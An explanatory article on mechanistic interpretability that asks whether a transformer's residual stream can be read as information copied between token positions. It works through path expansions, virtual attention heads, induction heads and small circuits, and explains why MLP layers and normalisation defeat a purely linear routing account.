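# Can a transformer's residual stream be analysed as a sequence of token movements?

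## What is the residual stream, and what could "token movement" mean?

In a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, the residual stream is the vector (a long list of numbers) that the network keeps for each position in its input. Every layer adds something to that vector. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a trained network's outputs from its internal computations. Researchers in this field often describe the computations as movement. Attention layers copy information from one position to another, so an explanation can list what information moved where. How much such a list can explain depends on what the other layers do to the vectors and on which sense of "movement" is meant.

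### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and scores every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates grammatical agreement at a distance with a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet". If each word is one token, this text has five positions. At position 5, a good model should score "are" above "is", because the verb must agree with the subject "keys", three positions back, and not with "cabinet".

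The model first looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector of length $d$. In the original transformer $d$ was 512, and current models use far larger values. Some models then add a second vector that encodes the token's position. *Curved Inference* (2025) explains that models with rotary position encoding instead encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention layers.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in a small model and 96 in the largest version of GPT-3. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part.

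The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $t$ with the keys at position $t$ and all earlier positions, turns the results into weights that sum to one (the softmax function does this), and averages the values with those weights. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, brings the average back to length $d$:

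$$a_{ti} = \operatorname{softmax}_{i \le t}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad o_t = W_O \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the queries and keys, often 64 or 128. The weights $a_{ti}$ are the head's attention pattern. Queries and keys determine where the head reads from (its QK circuit), while the value and output matrices determine what it copies and writes (its OV circuit). In the example, a head at position 5 might put most of its weight on position 2 and copy the fact that "keys" is plural. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) reported heads of roughly this kind, which copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words.

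The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry of the result, and multiplies again:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of the intermediate vector are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions. Each MLP layer applies the same matrices at every position. At position 5, it can use information from positions 1 to 4 only if attention has already written that information at position 5.

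Most current models also normalise the vector before it enters each of the two parts. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset. RMSNorm, a simpler variant, leaves out the subtraction. Both act on each position separately.

After the last layer and a final normalisation, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector at a position into one logit per vocabulary token. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

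### The stream as a sum

Write $h_t^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, so that $h_t^0$ is the embedding. One layer then performs two updates:

$$u_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + \sum_{r} o_t^{\ell,r}, \qquad h_t^{\ell} = u_t^{\ell} + m_t^{\ell}$$

Head $r$ computes its contribution, $o_t^{\ell,r}$, from the normalised streams at positions 1 to $t$. The MLP layer computes its contribution, $m_t^{\ell}$, from $u_t^{\ell}$ alone, which is the stream at position $t$ just after the attention output is added.

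Textbooks usually describe the attention part as joining the heads' averages end to end and multiplying the resulting long vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that cutting this matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum with one term per head. The two descriptions give identical numbers, so treating each head as a separate contributor loses no accuracy.

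Applying the updates again and again, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do in their survey of the field, gives the final stream as a single sum over all $L$ layers:

$$h_t^{L} = h_t^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\sum_{r} o_t^{\ell,r} + m_t^{\ell}\right)$$

In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the final residual stream at each position is the sum of 1,057 vectors: 1 embedding, 1,024 head contributions and 32 MLP contributions. This count leaves out the constant bias vectors that some models add in their attention layers. Each head contribution is itself a weighted sum over source positions, so at the last position of a 1,000-token prompt, the 1,024 head contributions split into 1,024,000 smaller vectors, one for each pair of a head and a position it reads from.

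The sum is exact for models that normalise before each part (pre-norm). The original transformer normalised after each addition, which rescales the running total, so the plain sum does not hold. In a pre-norm model the contributions add up, but each later one is a nonlinear function of the total so far. Removing one vector while the model runs may therefore change every later contribution, whereas subtracting it from the sum afterwards leaves the others unchanged.

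### Why "stream", and why a shared channel

Many papers call these vectors embeddings at every layer. Elhage and colleagues preferred "residual stream" because it emphasises that layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, and because it avoids suggesting that the vector at a position stands for the token there. Some of the vector's dimensions are often reserved for information about other tokens. The vector at "cabinet", for example, may well record that an earlier noun was plural. Jurafsky and Martin add that the stream represents the current token in the lower layers but usually represents the next token near the top, because the model is trained to predict it.

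Elhage and colleagues described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers read from it by a linear projection and write to it by addition, so a head in layer 20 can read what a head in layer 3 wrote without the layers in between having to pass it on. The additive design goes back to highway networks and their successors, residual networks (ResNets).

Whatever a layer writes to the residual stream stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this. A single head writes to a small subspace, so two heads can easily write to separate ones, but the model has far more heads and neurons in total than the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the MLP layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the layers above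 contain as many again. Their contributions have to overlap, which makes the raw vector hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues therefore studied the separate contributions and the connections between them rather than the stream directly.

### Three meanings of "movement"

Tokens never change place in a transformer, so "token movement" cannot be meant literally. Each layer takes in one vector per position and outputs one vector per position, in the same order. When a head copies information from "keys" to "cabinet", it leaves the vector at "keys" unchanged and adds to the existing vector at "cabinet". Arora, in *Some intuitions about transformers*, compares the positions to the cells of a Turing machine's tape, whose contents change while the cells stay in place.

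"Token movement" usually means that information is copied between positions, which attention does. The embedding at a position contains nothing about the rest of the text, and *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) notes that the stream becomes dependent on context only through the attention layers below. MLP layers and normalisation cannot bring in information from another position, though they can process what attention has already brought in. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes two axes of information flow, one up through the layers at a single position and the other across positions through the attention heads. Hybrid models are an exception because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also carry information along the sequence. Even when attention does the copying, "the token moved" is a loose description, because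 a head passes on only a projection of the source vector into a few dozen dimensions, blended with projections from other positions.

Token movement also has a geometric sense. A vector of length $d$ is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and adding a contribution moves the point, so each position traces a path through the layers from its embedding to its final vector. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) measured these paths in three model families and found that they curve more on reasoning tasks than on rewordings of a prompt. Other studies define the path differently. Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, lists mathematical models that treat tokens as interacting particles, measurements on individual prompts, and fits that run along the generated text instead of up the layers. Quemy's own study averaged the path over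 all the contexts in which a given token comes next. In the small model Pythia-160M, an affine map (a matrix and a constant offset) explained between 57% and 91% of the variation in the averaged steps, depending on the layer, and a nonlinear map added at most about three percentage points. But averaging had removed much of what depends on context. Of the variation that the fitted maps could explain, about 3% needed a nonlinear map for the averaged steps, compared with a median of 17% for the steps of individual vectors.

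Copying into a position displaces its vector, but so does an MLP layer or a head that reads only from its own position, and neither of these copies anything from elsewhere. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, separated copying from displacement experimentally. In a trained GPT-style model, they suppressed what attention brings in from the context, from a chosen layer upwards. The later the suppression began, the less it generally changed the predictions, while the vectors kept changing in ways that differed from token to token. Displacement in that model therefore continued after most of the copying that affected its predictions was over. What follows is mainly about copying between positions, and secondarily about displacement.

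### The routing account

The copying sense leads to a testable claim. A routing account explains a model's output purely by which position's information the model copied to which other position, and when. The account holds if the logits can be explained from the input tokens, the fixed matrices through which the heads copy, and a record of how much each position read from each other position in every head. It fails if the explanation also requires knowing what the MLP layers computed within each position. Without this restriction, the claim would be trivial, because a record of every vector at every layer would determine any model's output. The usual tests are ablation, which removes an internal value, and patching, which replaces it with one from another run. Either shows whether the output changes as the account predicts.

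An earlier token cannot affect a later prediction without copying, and this half of the claim is secure. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a version of it in *Sightline*, while studying programs that call language models and must track which of their inputs an output used. They took the derivative of a head's output at position $t$ with respect to the stream at an earlier position $s$. The earlier position can affect the head through its value or its key, and both terms of the derivative contain the attention weight $a_{ts}$ as a factor. If that weight is zero, a small change at $s$ has no first-order effect at $t$. Extending this across layers, they showed that a stretch of input has no first-order influence on a later position unless a path of nonzero attention weights connects the two.

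The other half, that copying is enough, is much harder to establish. In ordinary attention the softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so every position reads every earlier one at least slightly, and a list of which positions read which rules out nothing. Xu and colleagues also proved that a head can give an input a large weight without that input affecting the output, and that an input can determine the output even when its attention weight is small. In their collection of model calls from 2,103 families of open-source repositories, 12–14% of the inputs left no visible trace in the output.

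Attention patterns still help show which inputs a model uses. Their tool learned from labelled examples which patterns go with real use, and it then separated used from unused inputs with an average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 81 to 87 out of 100 on four models. But this result is not enough to support the routing account. If position 5 attends heavily to position 2, "keys" probably mattered to the prediction, but that doesn't explain why the logit of "are" went up rather than that of "is".

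## When is a transformer exactly a sum of movements between positions?

A transformer is exactly a sum of movements between positions if it has attention layers but no MLP layers, and if we take its attention patterns as given and ignore normalisation. Its logits are then a linear function of the input tokens, and this function is a sum of terms that each describe the information copied along one chain of heads. Elhage and colleagues derived this for models with up to two layers. The derivation doesn't explain the attention patterns, which a model computes from the text. From the second layer on, earlier heads can change the patterns of later ones.

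### A head as a pattern and a matrix

Let $x$ hold one vector of length $d$ per position. Let $A$ be a head's attention matrix, with the weight $a_{ti}$ in row $t$ and column $i$, and let $W_V$ be the matrix that produces the head's values. Multiplying by $W_V$, and later by $W_O$, changes each position's vector independently of the others. Averaging the values with $A$ combines vectors from different positions, using the same weights for every entry of a vector.

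The tensor product, $\otimes$, keeps these two kinds of operation apart. Its left factor acts across positions and its right factor acts within each vector. With $\text{Id}$ for the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the three steps become:

$$\text{head}(x) = (\text{Id} \otimes W_O)(A \otimes \text{Id})(\text{Id} \otimes W_V)\,x = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\,x$$

The left factors multiply together and the right factors multiply together, so the three steps combine into one. The head's output at position $t$ is $\sum_i a_{ti}\, W_O W_V x_i$.

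The OV circuit is thus a single $d \times d$ matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, which acts the same way for every attention pattern $A$. The query and key matrices likewise affect the output only through their product, $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, which turns a pair of vectors into an attention score. Running a model with these products multiplied out would be very slow but would give the same output.

For a given $A$, the head is linear in $x$, so doubling $x_i$ doubles the part of the output that comes from position $i$. But $A$ also depends on $x$, so the head as a whole is not linear. Elhage and colleagues dealt with this by imagining two runs of the model on the same text. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second uses the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. Both runs give the same logits for that text, but in the second run the logits are a linear function of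 the tokens. A routing account may also use the recorded patterns, because it is allowed a record of what each position read.

### One layer

Without any layers, a transformer can only embed each token and unembed it again. Its logits are $W_U W_E$ applied to the current token, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. It can at best learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token.

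One attention layer adds the outputs of its heads to the embedding before the unembedding. The whole model, $T$, is a product of three steps:

$$T = (\text{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_{r} A^{r} \otimes W_{OV}^{r}\Big)(\text{Id} \otimes W_E)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum with one term per path:

$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_{r} A^{r} \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^{r} W_E\big)$$

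The first term is the direct path from a token's embedding to the logits at the same position. Its left factor is $\text{Id}$, so it moves nothing between positions, and it can affect only the bigram part of the prediction. In trained models it tends to represent word pairs that general grammatical rules don't predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each remaining term belongs to one head, which takes tokens from the positions it attends to and converts them into changes in the logits. With 12 heads in the layer, there are 13 terms, which sum exactly to the model's output. Any bias vectors mostly amount to constants added to the logits.

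### Skip-trigrams

Each head's term involves two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table, $W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_E$, scores how strongly one token attends to another. The OV table, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, lists how much each source token would raise or lower the logit of each possible next token if the head attended fully to that source. Combining an entry from each table gives a pattern over three tokens: an earlier source token, the current token, and the next token whose logit changes. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram, because any amount of text can separate the first two tokens. In one of their examples, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" raise the logit of "nes", the middle of "Knesset".

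*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* found that most heads in its one-layer models copied tokens. A source token raised its own logit, and the QK table restricted this to places where that token could plausibly come next. The paper counted copying heads using the eigenvalues of the OV table. A positive eigenvalue means that some weighted combination of tokens raises its own logits, and by this measure 10 of 12 heads were clearly copying. The measure isn't conclusive, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens lower their own logits, but it agreed with manual inspection of the tables.

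Splitting a skip-trigram between two tables causes a characteristic error. Suppose a head raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK table must let both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV table must let "keep" raise both "mind" and "bay". Neither table can record which preposition goes with which noun, so the head also raises "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". A second head could separate the two phrases, but a model has too few heads to do this for every phrase. Elhage and colleagues found errors of this kind often, and thought the correct predictions that came with them probably outweighed them.

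The tables also leave out the effect of the softmax, which divides one unit of weight among all the positions a head can read. The effect of a skip-trigram therefore depends on the rest of the text. Suppose "keep" has an attention score of 4 and 20 other tokens have a score of 0. "Keep" then gets 73% of the weight. Adding one token with a score of 8 reduces this to below 2%, although no entry in either table has changed.

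This competition lets a one-layer model compute things that no sum of skip-trigrams can. Take texts whose first token is X or Y and whose second is P or R, followed by a fixed third token. The right answer is "yes" after XP and YR, and "no" after XR and YP. Any score that adds one number for the first token and another for the second has the same total over XP and YR as over XR and YP, so it can't be positive for the first two texts and negative for the other two. Two heads can solve the task. The first gives nearly all its weight to Y when Y is present, and copies nothing from it. When the first token is X, this head attends to the second token instead, and raises the logit of "yes" for P and of "no" for R. The second head does the same with X and Y swapped, except that it raises "no" for P and "yes" for R.

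If we record the patterns, we can still describe each of the four texts exactly as a sum of movements. But the recorded patterns already include the step that combined the two tokens.

The largest entries in a table may also not matter. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, expanded a one-layer model into its paths. The model had an MLP layer but no normalisation, so its direct path was still the fixed table $W_U W_E$. In that table, the largest entry for the token "IN" raised the logit of "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training text. The likely cause is that training cannot set each entry independently, because the table is 4,096 by 4,096 but the residual stream has only 256 dimensions.

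Other paths usually pushed "utions" back down, and the entry's effect on the output was about a thousandth of that of the most influential entries for "IN". When entries were sorted by effect on the output instead of size, the top ones were sensible upper-case continuations such as "T" and "E". Turner and colleagues found that deleting the least influential 70% of entries across the expanded model increased prediction loss by about 0.01 nats. The expansion into paths is exact, but finding out which entries matter to the output requires running the model on text.

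### Two layers and virtual heads

In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer reads a stream to which the first layer has already added its contributions. Those contributions can affect the later head in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues named after the matrix involved. In value composition (V-composition), the later head copies onward something that an earlier head wrote. In query composition (Q-composition) the earlier output alters the later head's queries, and in key composition (K-composition) it alters the keys. Only value composition appears as a separate term when we multiply out the logits with the patterns fixed:

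$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_{r} A^{r} \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^{r} W_E\big) + \sum_{r_1, r_2} \big(A^{r_2} A^{r_1}\big) \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^{r_2} W_{OV}^{r_1} W_E\big)$$

The middle sum runs over the heads of both layers, and the last sum over all pairs of a first-layer head $r_1$ and a second-layer head $r_2$. Each pair acts like a single head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the matrix product $A^{r_2} A^{r_1}$, and its OV matrix is the product of the two OV matrices.

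That product is also a valid attention pattern. Its entry for positions $t$ and $i$ is $\sum_s a^{r_2}_{ts}\, a^{r_1}_{si}$, which sums the weight over every intermediate position $s$. No entry is negative, each row still sums to one, and no position attends to a later one. Composing movements across any number of layers therefore gives another movement. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token combine into a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw previous-token heads but none that directly attended two tokens back, and suggested that virtual heads may already do this.

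The number of terms grows quickly with the number of layers. Two layers of 12 heads each give 1 direct path, 24 single heads and 144 virtual heads, or 169 terms in all. Twelve such layers would give $13^{12}$, about 23 trillion.

### A worked example

Take three positions with the vectors $x_1 = (1, 2)$, $x_2 = (0, 1)$ and $x_3 = (1, 1)$, and two layers with one head each. The patterns are fixed:

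$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

Head 1 reads the previous position, except at position 1, where it reads position 1 itself. At position 3, head 2 reads positions 2 and 3 equally. Head 1's OV matrix, $M_1$, swaps the two entries of a vector, and head 2's OV matrix, $M_2$, turns $(p, q)$ into $(0, 2p)$.

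This is the layer-by-layer calculation for position 3. In layer 1, position 2 receives $M_1 x_1 = (2, 1)$, so its vector becomes $(0,1) + (2,1) = (2,2)$. Position 3 receives $M_1 x_2 = (1, 0)$ and becomes $(1,1) + (1,0) = (2,1)$. In layer 2, head 2 averages these two new vectors to get $(2, 1.5)$, and $M_2$ maps that average to $(0, 4)$. The final vector at position 3 is $(2,1) + (0,4) = (2,5)$.

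Path by path, each term uses only the original vectors:

| Path to position 3 | Weights on positions 1, 2, 3 | Matrix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0, 0, 1 | none | (1, 1) |
| Head 1 | 0, 1, 0 | $M_1$ | (1, 0) |
| Head 2 | 0, ½, ½ | $M_2$ | (0, 1) |
| Head 1, then head 2 | ½, ½, 0 | $M_2 M_1$ | (0, 3) |
| Sum | | | (2, 5) |

The two methods agree. The fourth row of the table also shows that position 1 has half the weight in the virtual head, even though position 3 never reads position 1 in either layer. Information from position 1 moves to position 2 in layer 1, then to position 3 in layer 2. Doubling $x_1$ would change the output at position 3 from $(2,5)$ to $(2,7)$ if the patterns stayed the same. In a real model, the patterns might change because the heads would recompute them from the new vectors.

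### How much virtual heads matter

Elhage and colleagues measured the importance of the virtual heads in a small two-layer model trained on ordinary text. A virtual head has no activation of its own to delete, because it exists only in the expanded equation. They therefore removed whole classes of terms by running the model several times on the same text:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
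2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. Only the direct path now reaches the logits.
3. Run it with the saved patterns once more, adding the head outputs saved in the previous run. Those outputs came from the bare embeddings, so the logits now include the direct path and every single head, but no virtual heads.
4. Repeat, each time adding the outputs saved in the run before. Each repetition lets in paths that are one head longer.

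In the worked example, the second run would give $(1,1)$ at position 3, the third $(2,2)$ and the fourth the full $(2,5)$. The difference in loss between successive runs measures what each class of path adds to the model's predictions.

The virtual heads had only a small effect on the loss. Most of the model's performance came from the direct path and the single heads, of which those in the second layer were most worth studying. A language model of this size is therefore close to a sum of single movements, once we know its attention patterns. Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, which have many more of them. Virtual heads might also suit small tasks that would waste most of an ordinary head's capacity, such as passing on whether a text is in the first or third person.

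Every run in this test reused the attention patterns from the first run. In the second run, the second-layer heads kept patterns that depend on the first layer's output, even though the first layer added nothing to the stream. The test therefore measures only value composition, and a small result doesn't show how much the first layer matters through queries and keys.

### When heads change each other's patterns

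Query and key composition do not reduce to movement in the way that value composition does. Take a first-layer head with OV matrix $M_1$, and write $\bar{x}_t$ for the average of the original vectors that it reads at position $t$. The stream after layer 1 is then $x_t + M_1 \bar{x}_t$. A second-layer head scores position $s$ from position $t$ by multiplying two such sums, which gives four terms:

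$$x_t^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_s \;+\; (M_1\bar{x}_t)^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_s \;+\; x_t^{\top} W_{QK}\, M_1\bar{x}_s \;+\; (M_1\bar{x}_t)^{\top} W_{QK}\, M_1\bar{x}_s$$

The first term compares the two original tokens, as in a one-layer model. In the second term, the first head has moved information on the query side, in the third on the key side, and in the fourth on both. The score is still a sum over movements, but each term multiplies two vectors, so the score is not linear in the tokens. The softmax then exponentiates the score, which turns the sum into a product, and divides by the total over all positions. Removing one of the four terms therefore rescales the attention weights instead of subtracting a fixed amount from them, so the attention pattern is not a sum of separate movements.

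### The induction head

The main use that Elhage and colleagues found for composition in their two-layer models was the induction head. It looks for an earlier copy of the current token and predicts whatever came after it last time. It needs a second head, in an earlier layer, that copies information from each token to the next position. Suppose the text is "Mrs Potter met Mrs", with one token per word. The two heads arrive at "Potter" as follows:

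1. In layer 1, the previous-token head copies from every position to the next one. The stream at position 2 now holds "Potter", from its own embedding, and also a trace of "Mrs", in a different subspace.
2. In layer 2, the induction head at position 4 forms its query from the current token, "Mrs".
3. The same head forms its keys from the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at position 2 stands for "Mrs". It matches the query, and position 4 attends to position 2. Position 1 also holds "Mrs", but as its own token and not as its predecessor, so its key doesn't match.
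4. The OV circuit copies "Potter" from position 2 and raises its logit at position 4.

This is key composition. When the text contains no earlier copy of the current token, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and copies almost nothing.

One layer is not enough for this, because each key in a first layer depends only on the token at its position and on the position itself, not on the previous token. *Attention with Markov* reports supporting results for transformers trained on first-order Markov chains, a simpler kind of data in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. Models with two or more layers consistently formed induction heads and used them to estimate the transition probabilities from the input sequence. Single-layer models could only learn one fixed set of transition probabilities, and often got stuck predicting each symbol by its overall frequency.

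Elhage and colleagues tested whether induction heads rely on familiar word pairs by giving their model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier copy. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, later defined induction heads by this behaviour, because tracing the mechanism through the weights becomes much harder in large models with MLP layers. They argued that such heads may account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it sees more of a text. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for large models.

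The induction head is a hard case for the routing account. With the patterns fixed, the logit of "Potter" comes from the embedding at position 2, through one head in layer 2. The previous-token head is not on that path, so an expansion of the logits attributes none of the prediction to it. Yet without it the induction head would not have attended to position 2. The patterns show both movements, from position 1 to position 2 and from position 2 to position 4, but not that the first caused the second. Gradients can also fail to show this link, because when a head attends almost entirely to one position, a small change in the key barely alters the attention weight. The "Mrs" at position 1 then appears to have little influence.

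Elhage and colleagues later corrected their diagram of how the heads in this model connect. The original showed substantial composition of only one kind, key composition between a single previous-token head and the induction heads. Because of a bug in their matrix library, the calculation had measured how far a later head's queries use the subspace that an earlier head writes to, rather than the general strength of each connection. That quantity is large for induction heads and small for most other kinds of composition, so the diagram had filtered the others out. The corrected diagram shows more composition, and two of the induction heads also depend on a first-layer head that reads the last several tokens. The link to the previous-token head remained as important as before. The bug affected no other diagram, so the finding that virtual heads added little to the loss still holds.

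### A minimal circuit for indirect objects

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a single task. In ordinary English, the task is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Adhikari reduced the sentence to a start token, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker at which the model must answer. Six names give 60 such sequences, and the models trained on all of them. The models had an eight-dimensional residual stream and no MLP layers or normalisation, so the path expansion applies to them exactly.

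A one-layer model with a single head failed. Its head attended to both names about equally and raised the logit of each, so each got a probability of about 0.5. With two heads and the same number of parameters, the model answered every sequence correctly. The first head's output pointed roughly along the sum of the two names' directions, and the second's pointed roughly along the correct name's direction minus the wrong one's. Adding the two outputs largely cancels the wrong name's direction and leaves the correct one's.

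Fixed attention patterns would have been enough for such a rigid format. One head could have copied the names at positions 2 and 3, while another read position 4 and lowered the logit of the name there. But in the trained model, the second head's attention pattern depended on which name was repeated, so the pattern already contained part of the answer.

Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, and removed the first layer's output separately from the second layer's queries, values and keys. Accuracy dropped by about 100% for queries, 93% for values and 27% for keys. If these are percentage points, the drops correspond to roughly 60, 56 and 16 of the 60 sequences. Adhikari concluded that the layers compose mainly through queries and keys, but removing value composition did almost as much damage as removing query composition. The small effect of virtual heads in Elhage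 and colleagues' model is therefore not a general property of two-layer transformers. Adhikari's model is still an exact sum of movements once its attention patterns are recorded, but that sum takes the patterns as given. It doesn't explain the query composition that helped produce them, and without that composition the model got almost every answer wrong.

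## Why do MLP layers and normalisation break that description?

In a full transformer, the final residual stream is still a sum of contributions, but each contribution depends nonlinearly on earlier ones, so the sum is not a linear function of the input tokens even when the attention patterns are fixed. The nonlinear function inside each MLP layer can make one token's effect depend on another token. Normalisation divides every contribution by a number that depends on all of them. The MLP layers are the greater obstacle, because they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, whereas several groups have removed normalisation from trained models with little loss in performance.

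### How far the path expansion reaches

The path expansion still works up to the inputs of the first MLP layer's neurons. Elhage and colleagues showed this for a one-layer model without normalisation or biases. With fixed attention patterns, the neurons' inputs are:

$$\text{Id} \otimes W_1 W_E + \sum_{r} A^{r} \otimes \big(W_1 W_{OV}^{r} W_E\big)$$

This is the earlier formula for the logits with $W_1$, the MLP layer's input matrix, in place of the unembedding. It gives how much each token raises or lowers each neuron's input, directly or through a head. A second fixed table, $W_U W_2$, gives each neuron's effect on the logits. Only the activation function $\sigma$ lies between the two tables, and no fixed matrix can replace it. In a deeper model, the next MLP layer reads a stream that includes the first one's output, so the nonlinear steps are composed.

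### A neuron that needs two tokens

Suppose that tokens A and B can each appear at an earlier position, and that two heads with fixed attention patterns copy from those positions to a later one. A delivers $a = 1$ to a neuron there and B delivers $b = 1$. Any other token delivers 0. The neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$:

| Tokens present | $a$ | $b$ | $a + b - 1$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
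| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

If the output were a sum of one number for A, one for B and a constant, the first and last rows would add up to the same total as the two middle rows. But the first and last rows add up to 1, and the middle rows add up to 0.

The output therefore can't be credited to either token alone, and different rules divide it differently. Removing either A or B from the text with both tokens lowers the output by 1, so crediting each token with the effect of removing it gives a total of 2. Adding either token to the text with neither changes nothing, so crediting each token with the effect of adding it gives a total of 0. If we add the tokens one after the other, the second gets all the credit. Averaging over both orders gives each token one half. The halves add up to the right total, but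 they depend on our choice to average, and nothing about the neuron makes that choice more correct than another.

A record of movements can't show whether the neuron's output is a plain sum either. If the neuron's bias were 0 instead of −1, its outputs for the four texts would be 2, 1, 1 and 0, a plain sum, but the heads would still have read the same positions with the same weights. In the one-layer task with X, Y, P and R, the recorded attention patterns already included the step that combined the two tokens. Here the patterns are identical in all four texts, and the neuron combines the tokens afterwards, inside one position.

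We could also record whether the neuron is on. In the text with both tokens it is on, and its output is $a + b - 1$, so A contributes 1, B contributes 1 and the bias contributes −1. Recording this makes the neuron linear for that one text, just as recording attention patterns makes attention linear. (Transcoders, which are learned replacements for MLP layers, depend on a similar record of which units are active.) But whether the neuron is on depends on both tokens together, and the MLP layer computes this within the position, so a routing account cannot include it.

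### The "residual expansion" and its correction

It is tempting to expand a full transformer into paths anyway. An informal online post did so under the name "residual expansion". It started from a correct description of one layer, in which $\circ$ means that the function on the right acts first:

$$T = (\text{MLP} + \text{Id}) \circ (\text{Att} + \text{Id})$$

The post then multiplied out the brackets to get $\text{MLP} \circ \text{Att} + \text{MLP} + \text{Att} + \text{Id}$. It did the same for any number of layers, and so treated the whole model as a sum of independent paths. Joseph Miller pointed out in a comment that this is wrong, because an MLP layer applied to a sum does not give the sum of its outputs for each part. The post's author agreed and added a note that the mathematics was wrong. Attention has the same problem unless we hold its attention patterns constant.

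A stream with a single entry is enough to show the error. Let the input be $x = 1$, let the attention part copy its input, and let the MLP layer compute $\text{ReLU}(s - 1)$. Attention raises the stream from 1 to 2. The MLP layer then adds $\text{ReLU}(2 - 1) = 1$, so the result is 3. The false expansion applies the MLP layer separately to the input and the attention output. Both are 1, so the MLP layer gives 0 each time, and the four terms add up to $1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2$. This total is 1 too low because the MLP layer outputs 1 only when it is applied to the sum of the two parts.

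### Two valid views

Two similar descriptions are correct. The first is the factorised view, which is the sum of contributions, $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$ in the example. The second is a graph with an edge from every component to every later one, which we can draw because each component's input is also a sum of earlier outputs. Miller calls replacing what one component passes to one other "edge patching", whereas ordinary patching replaces a component's output for everything that receives it.

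The treeified view separates whole paths. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, define it by giving every path its own copy of the input. For two blocks $f_0$ and $f_1$, the network becomes:

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

When all four copies are equal, this is the original network. It has four paths but only three terms in the outer sum, because two of the paths meet inside $f_1$. With the numbers from the example, setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the result from 3 to 2, and so does setting $x_3$ to 0 or setting both to 0. The two separate reductions add up to 2, but setting both to 0 lowers the result by only 1. We can therefore change a path to see its effect, but we can't treat the size of that effect as the path's share of the output.

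Some hypotheses require this view. Miller gives the example of two paths through the same MLP layer, each from a different head before it to a different head after it. Patching both paths requires running the MLP layer on two different inputs and passing on both results, which is impossible by patching edges. However, the computation needed to patch paths generally grows exponentially with the number of layers.

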